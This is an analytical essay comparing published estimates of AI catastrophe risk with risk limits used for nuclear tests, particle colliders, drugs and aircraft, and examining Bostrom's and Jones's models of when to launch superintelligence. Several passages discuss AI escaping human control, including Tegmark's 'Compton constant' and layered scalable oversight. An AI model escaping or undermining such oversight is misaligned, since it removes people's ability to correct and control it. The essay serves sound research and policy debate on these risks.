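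The number people remember came from Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported him saying that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large.

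Compton's figure is therefore poor evidence of the actual risk. It is better evidence of the risk he would have tolerated, because he apparently never corrected Buck's account, as Kent points out. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing them all means about 7,000 expected deaths. Hubinger's 10 percent is more than 30,000 times Compton's figure, even though Compton was weighing a single test against the needs of a world war.

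### Particle colliders and Mars samples

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Critics feared it might create a black hole, make empty space collapse into a different state, or produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but his comments still set off a surge of media inquiries. Wilczek was one of the four physicists who reviewed the collider's safety.

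*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, concluded that well-established physics "firmly excluded" a catastrophe. It also noted that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. About 10^47 of these had occurred close enough for their effects to have reached us, and none had made space collapse. RHIC would add only about 2 × 10^11 collisions, so the chance that one of them would make space collapse was at most about 2 in 10^36.

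The evidence on strangelets was weaker. The Moon has survived cosmic rays, but using that to put a limit on the risk required assumptions about how strangelets would form and move. Depending on those assumptions, the upper bound on the risk from running RHIC for ten years ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory and declined to say what upper limit on the risk would be acceptable.

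Kent's paper is largely a response to that omission. The review's first version said that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. But as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the collider partly because of the original version, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to get approval again.

A separate group of physicists put the risk of RHIC destroying the Earth below 2 in 100 million over ten years, and said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent showed that the second claim did not follow from the first. Over 50 million decades, a risk at that limit adds up to an average of one catastrophe, so their bound was consistent with a high chance of destroying the Earth within that period.

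He also multiplied the ten-year bound by the world's population, then about six billion, to get an average of 120 deaths. In his view, no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, so a risk equal to the bound was unacceptable too. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, reportedly called this multiplication "absurd", but the slope of the British F-N line is based on the same reasoning.

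Kent based his acceptable limit on British guidelines for nuclear waste, which he interpreted as ruling out more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Scaling that to six billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 per year. By that standard, a 10 percent risk over ten years is about ten trillion times too high. Kent also calculated a limit that includes future generations. If ten billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, each for a hundred years, extinction would prevent about 10^17 lives, which would tighten the limit to 1 in 10^22 per year. He acknowledged that counting future lives is controversial. Both limits, like the extended F-N lines, are extrapolations from small local accidents.

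Kent stressed that the collider figures were upper bounds, and that the true risk was zero if current theory was right. But Hubinger's 10 percent is his estimate of the risk itself. The physicists also had a strong theoretical case that the disaster could not happen, whereas Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

Even a strong theoretical case could be mistaken. In his companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent wrote that researchers often dismiss a hypothesis with a 1 percent chance of being right, but that even a one in a million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when they are ruling out a global catastrophe. He wanted one group to make the case for safety and another to look for flaws in it.

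In 2012, an advisory group of the European Science Foundation recommended that missions bringing rocks back from Mars keep the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle into Earth's environment below one in a million. The implied limit on the chance of catastrophe is much lower, by an unknown factor, because a catastrophe would also require the particle to carry a living organism that could survive on Earth and cause harm on a huge scale.

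### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to calculate their own version of Compton's figure before they release superintelligent systems. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that his own calculation gave a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He wants several companies to agree on a method and use it, which he thinks would put political pressure on companies to comply.

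*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. The paper calls the Compton story apocryphal and gives his figure as three in 100,000, ten times the number Kent quotes. Unlike the constant, Compton's figure concerned extinction.

The physicists before Trinity could use known laws to compare energy gains with losses, but the Compton constant depends on how well people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* considers having weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones, which then oversee systems stronger still. Researchers can measure how often this works with existing models, but they have to extrapolate to apply the results to superintelligence.

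The constant also needs a time unit, because it covers a single round of oversight. If any failure would mean a permanent loss of control, the chance of losing control grows with every round. With a 1 percent chance of failure per round, the chance of losing control within ten years would be about 10 percent at one round a year and about 70 percent at one round a month.

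## Whether the percentages can be treated as risk estimates

A reactor's core damage frequency and Evan Hubinger's 10 percent can both be stated as yearly risks, but people arrive at them in very different ways. Critics of premise 3 argue that only the reactor's figure is a risk estimate.

### Personal and modelled probabilities

Engineers calculate a reactor's accident risk from the failure rates of its pumps, power supplies and operators, many of which they have measured. A critic who thinks a pump fails twice as often as the engineers assumed can replace that number and see how much the total changes. A personal probability can't be checked this way. Nobody has built a superintelligent AI system, so there is no record of how often such systems escape control, and Dario Amodei gave no calculation behind his 25 percent that a critic could correct.

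Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that people who give estimates like his own 10 to 20 percent are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios. In an interview covered in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he said the chance of an AI takeover is very likely above 1 percent and below 99 percent, a much weaker claim that he thought nearly all experts could accept.

Modelled probabilities also depend on judgement. The reviewers of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study couldn't tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, and Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX depended on a mistaken assumption about how quickly pilots would react. Unlike the AI leaders' percentages, though, these estimates rested on assumptions that other people could examine.

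A track record can also justify trust in personal probabilities. If it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, she is well calibrated, and people can trust her numbers without knowing how she reached them. Nobody can build such a record for extinction forecasts. Researchers can score the same people on short-term questions, but this may not help much. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that people who disagreed about long-term risk made surprisingly similar short-term forecasts.

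### How far informed estimates spread

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Half of those asked put the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5 percent or more, and this median is the most widely quoted survey figure. The mean was 16 percent, because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question's wording, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, so the company leaders' figures are above the median but not unusual.

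Other surveys asked about different events, and the estimates vary widely depending on the event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median forecast was 1 percent if AI advances slowly and 5 percent if it advances rapidly. Someone could therefore quote either 62 percent or 1 percent from the same panel as the chance of an "AI catastrophe".

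In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a lower threshold than extinction and a much shorter period. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating severity only for risks within their expertise. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similarly severe damage to something like democracy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments take no new precautions.

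Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would class a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group behind the study, drew the comparison with nuclear power and aviation in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). But Saeri and colleagues caution that the study's figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The 24 categories also overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some catastrophes several times. The results support the general worry that AI could do enormous damage soon, but not any particular chance of extinction. One of the five risks that stayed above 10 percent with cost-effective precautions was environmental harm, which is not the kind of catastrophe Hubinger meant.

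| Survey | Event | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | Median 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | Same | 100 years | Median 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
| Saeri and colleagues, AI experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | By 2030 | Mean 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities", the highest of the 24 risks |

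The medians also hide deep disagreements, which discussion has done little to resolve. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts initially gave a 6 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.5 percent. After months of debate, with prizes for the most useful arguments, the experts gave 3 percent and the superforecasters 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

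A later project brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood one another's arguments. They also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the dispute, but even the best of these was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

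Much of the disagreement between the concerned group and the sceptics was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. So the sceptics' low figure for this century doesn't mean they consider advanced AI safe.

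Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and professionals to find the source of such disagreements. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a tool that people can control, and those in the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Those in the first cluster tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own and that operators could always switch them off. The experts therefore disagreed about what kind of thing they were assessing, unlike reactor engineers, who may disagree about how often a valve sticks but share an understanding of what a valve is.

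Respondents who knew less about AI safety research were less worried, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. But the correlation was weak, and it could also arise because worried people read more about the subject.

### How the question changes the answer

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the extinction question. Respondents asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in general gave a median answer of 5 percent. Those asked only about cases where people are unable to control AI gave a median of 10 percent, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so can't be more likely. Describing a specific way it could happen apparently made the outcome seem more probable.

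Examples of rare events had a much larger effect on the public's estimates. In an experiment Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, several hundred people first gave a median 2 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After researchers showed them the odds of some unlikely events, the median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Some people may have chosen the lowest number they saw, because when the researchers removed the rarest examples, several respondents chose the new lowest figure.

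If company leaders' numbers were equally fragile, comparing them with regulatory limits would be worthless. Karger said in 2024 that nobody had yet repeated the experiment with experts. Katja Grace, who led the researcher survey, gives reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to doubt that experts who say 5 percent mean something thousands of times smaller. Someone who thinks in whole percentages and believes the risk is tiny would probably answer 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI also gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't. Amodei and Hubinger have worked on the subject for years, so this second reason applies even more strongly to them.

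### Who answers

About 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace's team invited took part, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

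AI Impacts answers that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Grace's team also found that the median was still 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. That is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result. But it also supports Dietterich's other complaint, that most respondents had not analyzed the risk carefully. An estimate is not very informative if people who have barely considered the question give the same one as everyone else.

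A self-selected audience can give very different estimates. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked nearly the same question of people attending a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent. They were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers, but most of the gap with the researchers' 5 percent presumably reflects who chose to attend.

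Company leaders are a self-selected group too, and the direction of the bias is unclear. Someone who thought AI harmless would have little reason to found a company devoted to AI safety, as Amodei did. But anyone certain of disaster would presumably work elsewhere, and Kestin and Soares note that AI careers could disproportionately attract people who think the dangers are small.

Concern extends beyond the AI field. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) discusses the Institute for Security and Technology's survey *AI and the Future of National Security*, whose respondents had no obvious stake in AI companies' success. Forty percent of them gave at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more.

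### Who has to prove what

Even if the critics are right that the percentages are little better than guesses, supporters of the argument can reply that this doesn't help the developers, because safety regulation usually requires the operator to show that the risk is low. The FAA would not certify a new airliner if its manufacturer said nobody could estimate how often it would crash. HSE applied the same principle to nuclear safety software, and Stuart Russell applies it when he asks AI companies to prove they can keep control of their systems.

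With this reply, the argument no longer needs an accurate number in premise 1, but its conclusion is weaker. A developer that can't show its risk is below a limit hasn't shown that it is acceptably safe, but its true risk might still be tiny.

In some cases the regulator carries the burden of proof instead of the operator. In the benzene case of 1980, the US workplace regulator had to show a significant risk before it could tighten the limit. Benzene was already in use when the regulator acted, whereas aircraft makers need permission before anyone flies in their product. Someone who thinks AI should follow the benzene model can reasonably demand evidence of danger before AI is restricted. Even under that model, the regulator could rely on disputed estimates, so developers could not settle the matter by pointing out that the numbers are uncertain.

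Being unsure of an estimate also doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. A sceptic might be 90 percent sure that AI poses no extinction risk, but allow a 10 percent chance that Hubinger's figure of 10 percent over ten years is right. The sceptic's own estimate would then be 1 percent over ten years, or about 1 in 1,000 per year, which is ten times Britain's ceiling of 1 in 10,000. To get down to the ceiling, the sceptic would have to be 99 percent sure that there is no risk. However, the same reasoning would work for any sufficiently alarming claim, even a crank's, so it applies only if there is some reason to give the claim weight.

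### How wrong the leaders would have to be

The argument could also survive if the leaders have greatly overestimated the risk. A yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 allows a total risk of about 0.1 percent over ten years. Hubinger's 10 percent is 100 times that, so he would have to be too high by a factor of 100 before the true risk met the limit. For a stated probability P over n years and a yearly limit L:

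error factor = P ÷ (1 − (1 − L)^n)

The table applies this to several estimates, treating every outcome as one that kills everyone. That overstates the risk of death in the researchers' figure, which includes disempowerment, and in Amodei's. The hundred-year span used for Amodei's figure is also an assumption.

| Estimate | To meet the British ceiling (1 in 10,000) | To meet the broadly acceptable level (1 in a million) | To meet Russell's looser limit (1 in 100 million) |
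|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 10% in 10 years | 100 times too high | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Amodei, 25% over 100 years | 25 | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| AI researchers, 5% in 100 years | 5 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Tournament AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 4 | 380 | 38,000 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | Already meets it | 49 | 4,900 |

Whether these margins are large enough depends on how wrong such estimates tend to be. Nobody knows that, but disagreement between informed people gives a rough guide. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of about 170. If Hubinger's estimate were too high by that factor, the corrected figure would be below the British ceiling but still about 60 times the broadly acceptable level and thousands of times Russell's limit.

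The claim that AI's risk is intolerable under the British ceiling is therefore less well supported than people who quote the leaders' figures often suggest. It depends on accepting the more worried experts' estimates, because the superforecasters' estimate would fall below the ceiling. The claim that the risk is too high to be broadly acceptable is much better supported. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent by 2100 would be about 16 times the limit for broadly acceptable risk if the catastrophe killed everyone.

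The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gives similar results. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe under rapid progress at 10 percent. If such a catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity and everyone is equally exposed, each person has at least a 1 percent chance of dying from it by 2100, about 1.4 times the British ceiling. Under slow progress, the minimum is about a quarter of the ceiling but still 27 times the broadly acceptable level.

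Only the public's revised answer of one in 30 million would satisfy every limit, including Russell's strictest limit of one in a billion per year. Anyone who relies on that answer has to explain why a list of rare events made people more accurate rather than just prompting them to write a smaller number.

### Whether the standard would ban every new technology

A developer might object that the burden-of-proof reply sets an impossible standard, because nobody can measure the risk of something that doesn't exist yet. A rule that forbids unmeasured risks would have stopped the first aircraft and the first nuclear reactor.

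Regulators have licensed many technologies whose risks they couldn't measure. Early nuclear regulators relied on layers of protection instead of measurement, and the FAA still relies on a disciplined development process for complex software. An AI developer could ask for similar treatment, but outsiders would need to be able to inspect its safeguards and have good reason to expect them to work. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence suggests that the company couldn't offer such safeguards today.

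New technologies can also begin on a small scale. An aircraft's first flight endangers its crew and perhaps some people on the ground, and engineers can study a crash before the aircraft carries passengers. An unknown probability is easier to accept when the worst outcome is limited and people can learn from it. Extinction would kill everyone and leave no one to learn from it. Most inventions don't carry that risk, so a strict standard for extinction risks would not restrict them.

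That leaves the problem of deciding which technologies pose such a risk, since anyone can imagine a disaster. Before the RHIC particle collider started, physicists could answer fears about it with established theory and evidence from cosmic rays. No comparable argument rules out a catastrophe from superintelligence, and many people who study or build AI take the possibility seriously. The surveys are more useful as evidence of this concern than as measurements of the risk. AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are unreliable but argues that they show some people working in AI are worried, which justifies a serious investigation.

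The standard wouldn't necessarily ban existing AI products. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. A developer might be able to show that a particular model lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, without giving a probability for AI as a whole. The objection is largely correct for a system that clearly had those abilities, because nobody can yet make the required case, and the standard would amount to a ban until someone could.

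## Whether AI's benefits justify accepting more risk

Part of premise 4 is that AI's benefits don't justify a laxer risk limit. Regulators do often accept more risk in return for a benefit, as HSE does with the risks it calls tolerable.

Drug regulators accept much larger risks. The FDA approves a drug if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will take it, so a side effect that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable in a cancer treatment. In 1992 the agency approved high-dose interleukin-2 for kidney cancer that had spread, although the drug had killed about 4 percent of patients in trials, 400 times HSE's yearly ceiling for the public. But tumours shrank substantially in about 15 percent of patients, some of whom stayed free of cancer for years, and the disease was usually fatal without effective treatment.

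Regulators will therefore sometimes allow a risk of several percent. But these patients were already dying, each could refuse the drug, and it endangered nobody else. The FDA had also seen results from a few hundred people before it let doctors prescribe the drug to others.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped to popularise the idea that AI could cause human extinction, likens building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Stuart Russell and others have made. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If nobody builds one, everyone alive today will die anyway, most within a few decades.

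His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He takes the average person to have about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). Suppose that a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, and otherwise gives everyone these long lives. It raises life expectancy if:

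(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent

The result holds even if success would give people far less than 1,400 years of life. If it added only 20 years to the average life, a launch would still raise life expectancy at any risk of death below 33 percent. At a 25 percent risk, the figure Dario Amodei gave for things going really badly, success would have to add about 13 years for a launch to break even. At Evan Hubinger's 10 percent, it would have to add between four and five.

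### How long to wait

A choice between building AI now and never building it is unrealistic, so Bostrom's later models allow a delay. In these models, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people continue to die of other causes.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent and a year of research would cut it by a tenth, to 18 percent. Waiting that year would give another 2 percent of people the chance of a long life. But in the model, 2.5 percent of people die each year, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years. Four-fifths of those who die would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also deprives 2 percent of people of long lives. The gain and loss almost cancel out, and the best delay is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, a year of research would save 5 percent of people and the delay would deprive only about 1.25 percent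 of long lives, so a much longer wait is worthwhile.

The table shows the best delay if research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. Each row adds an assumption to the row above.

| Model | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts years of life equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Discounts future years by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
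| Life after success is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting favours waiting because it gives little weight to the distant centuries of a very long life. Diminishing value also favours waiting, because adding ten years to a short life matters more than adding ten years to a life of 1,390 years. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Even in the last row, though, someone who started with a 50 percent risk would launch once the risk had fallen to about 21 percent.

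The rate of progress matters as much as the starting risk. A short delay is enough when research makes the system safer very quickly, and there is little reason to wait when research achieves almost nothing. With no progress at all, the choice is again to launch now or never. At a starting risk of 50 percent, launching immediately is then better in the simplest version, but never launching is better in the version with discounting.

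The simple model also overstates the harm of a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8 percent of the world's population. The model's rate of 2.5 percent is three times as high because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. At the real death rate, waiting a year at 20 percent risk would deprive about 0.6 percent of people of their long lives and save 2 percent. Waiting would remain worthwhile until the risk fell to roughly 7 percent, which would take about ten years instead of eight months.

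### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest when researchers can study a finished system that hasn't yet been widely deployed. In his models that assume this, the best plan is usually to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best pause ranges from zero to 1.3 years across his eight scenarios. He also models safety tests, which increase the expected benefit because people can launch sooner if a system passes and wait longer if it fails. The tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

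Bostrom doesn't advocate launching superintelligence at a 97 percent risk. When a reader suggested that the simple model implied that such a risk was acceptable, he replied in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody fully controls the timing.

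He also says a pause could backfire by coming too early, pushing development into military programmes or less careful countries, or becoming permanent. He looks more favourably on a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, because this would need no new regulator and would end when a rival caught up. But he estimates any current lead at a few months, shorter than many of the delays in his tables.

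### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones examines whether greater wealth could justify a risk of extinction. He supposes that AI would raise economic growth from 2 percent to 10 percent a year but carry a one-time chance of killing everyone, and he calculates the highest chance worth accepting.

Whether AI's benefits justify more risk depends mainly on risk aversion, which in Jones's model measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. At 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, so people who live comfortably have much more to lose from extinction than they could gain from growth. Jones uses American figures that value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption.

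The table gives the highest acceptable chance of extinction, including for an extreme case in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich immediately.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, no amount of wealth alone would justify a 10 percent chance of extinction. But if AI also halved the death rate, which in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, even a 25 percent risk would be barely acceptable. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the value of longer life doesn't diminish the way the value of extra wealth does. The economic case for taking a risk as large as the AI leaders' estimates therefore depends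 heavily on medical progress.

In another version of Jones's model, the risk builds up for as long as people use the AI. If each year of 10 percent growth carries a 1 percent chance of extinction, someone with a risk aversion of 1 should continue for 40 years. Consumption would then rise 55-fold, but there would be a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. Someone with a risk aversion of 2 should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk reaches 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, nobody with a risk aversion of 1 or more should use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both yearly risks for illustration, so the results show how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions and don't support any particular limit.

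Jones and Bostrom both find that people would disagree about the gamble even if they agreed on the odds. Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption would improve their lives more. Bostrom adds that old and ill people have less to lose from an early launch and may not survive a delay. If society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, as some ethical theories recommend, the best launch date is earlier.

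### Future generations

Bostrom counts only people alive today. He acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work. In a 2003 paper that did count them, he found that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the omission irresponsible. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls Bostrom's statement about the paper's scope "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom distance himself from reckless conclusions that policymakers might adopt. When readers made similar criticisms, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse a view that counts only existing people, but that it could be one part of a sound ethical view and so is worth studying separately.

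A small concern for the future greatly lengthens the delay before launch in the simple model. One reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy to protect future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

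Many people also care about their children and grandchildren. Bostrom suggests that this roughly cancels out, since younger people care about parents and grandparents who would benefit from an earlier launch. But his argument covers only relatives who are already alive, and Häggström objects that he himself cares about future generations too.

Jones found that giving the future more weight doesn't always reduce the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as future generations are given more weight, because extinction would destroy so much. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit can rise above 90 percent, because people in every later generation would live longer. In a simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. The population would eventually double, so someone who wanted to maximise total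 wellbeing would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction.

This result holds only if the choice is between AI now and no AI at all. If a safer system could bring the same medical advances 20 years later, the people who died in the meantime would lose a great deal, but later generations would lose almost nothing. If the future is long enough, avoiding even a small chance of extinction would be worth more to them than 20 years of faster progress.

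### Killing some people to extend other people's lives

Bostrom notes that his probability of catastrophe could equally stand for the share of the population that a launch would kill. It follows, as one reader pointed out, that if a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is worth taking for 1,400-year lives, so is a plan that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the rest long lives, although almost everyone would find that plan monstrous.

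The objection also applies to much lower risks. By the same calculation, a 10 percent chance of extinction is equivalent to killing about 800 million people to extend everyone else's lives. Adrian Kent used a similar equivalence in his argument about the RHIC particle collider.

Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the average outcome is the same. He added that some people care about equality of outcomes, and the plan that kills a fixed share would leave some people dead and others with very long lives. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is less persuasive when a company deliberately launches a system it believes has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The inequality is a real difference, but someone who values future generations would still prefer the certain deaths to the gamble,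 because the survivors could have descendants.

Jones's model treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, though he notes that many people would consider extinction worse. Anyone who shares that view should set a lower limit on acceptable risk than his table gives.

### Later AI instead of no AI

The surgery analogy is strongest if refusing the operation means certain death. A patient who could have a much safer operation next year should usually wait, and Bostrom's models that include a delay give the same result. Jones also acknowledges that it may be best to postpone AI while safety research can still reduce the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model to allow for a pause and for economic growth from sources other than advanced AI. Both changes weakened the case for accepting a high risk.

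Some people doubt that a delay would remain temporary. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart after a pause. Developers would then have to rely on the much slower improvement of computer chips. Bostrom worries that the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer another postponement.

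These are serious objections to a badly designed pause, but neither shows that stopping now would be permanent. Even slow progress in chips could eventually lead to superintelligence. A delay of several decades would be a severe loss for people who died during it, but a much smaller one for humanity as a whole.

Medical progress could also reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom says that a 50-year delay might make sense if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence. A reader criticised him for not estimating how likely such a breakthrough is, given how much it could change his conclusions. Bostrom answered that research on ageing has been slow so far, but that AI systems short of superintelligence might speed it up. If they did, people could get some of the benefit his argument is based on without taking the largest risk.

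### Uncertain benefits

Nobody has shown that superintelligence would cure ageing, or that everyone would receive the treatment. Bostrom partly anticipates this doubt by considering a gain of only 20 years. But in his simplest model, uncertainty about the benefit makes surprisingly little difference. Suppose a successful launch has only a 1 percent chance of raising life expectancy to 1,400 years and otherwise leaves it at 40. Life expectancy after a successful launch would then average about 54 years, which is enough to justify a 25 percent chance that everyone dies. The result is the same if the treatment is certain to work but only one person in a hundred receives it.

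A weakness of the rule is that anyone who promises a long enough life can use it to justify almost any gamble, however doubtful the promise. Counting each extra year of life as worth less than the one before limits this problem, which is a good reason to prefer Bostrom's more complicated models to the 97 percent figure.

People could also survive the launch of superintelligence and end up worse off. One reader objected that a small group might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models don't include outcomes worse than death, and adding them would lower the acceptable risk.

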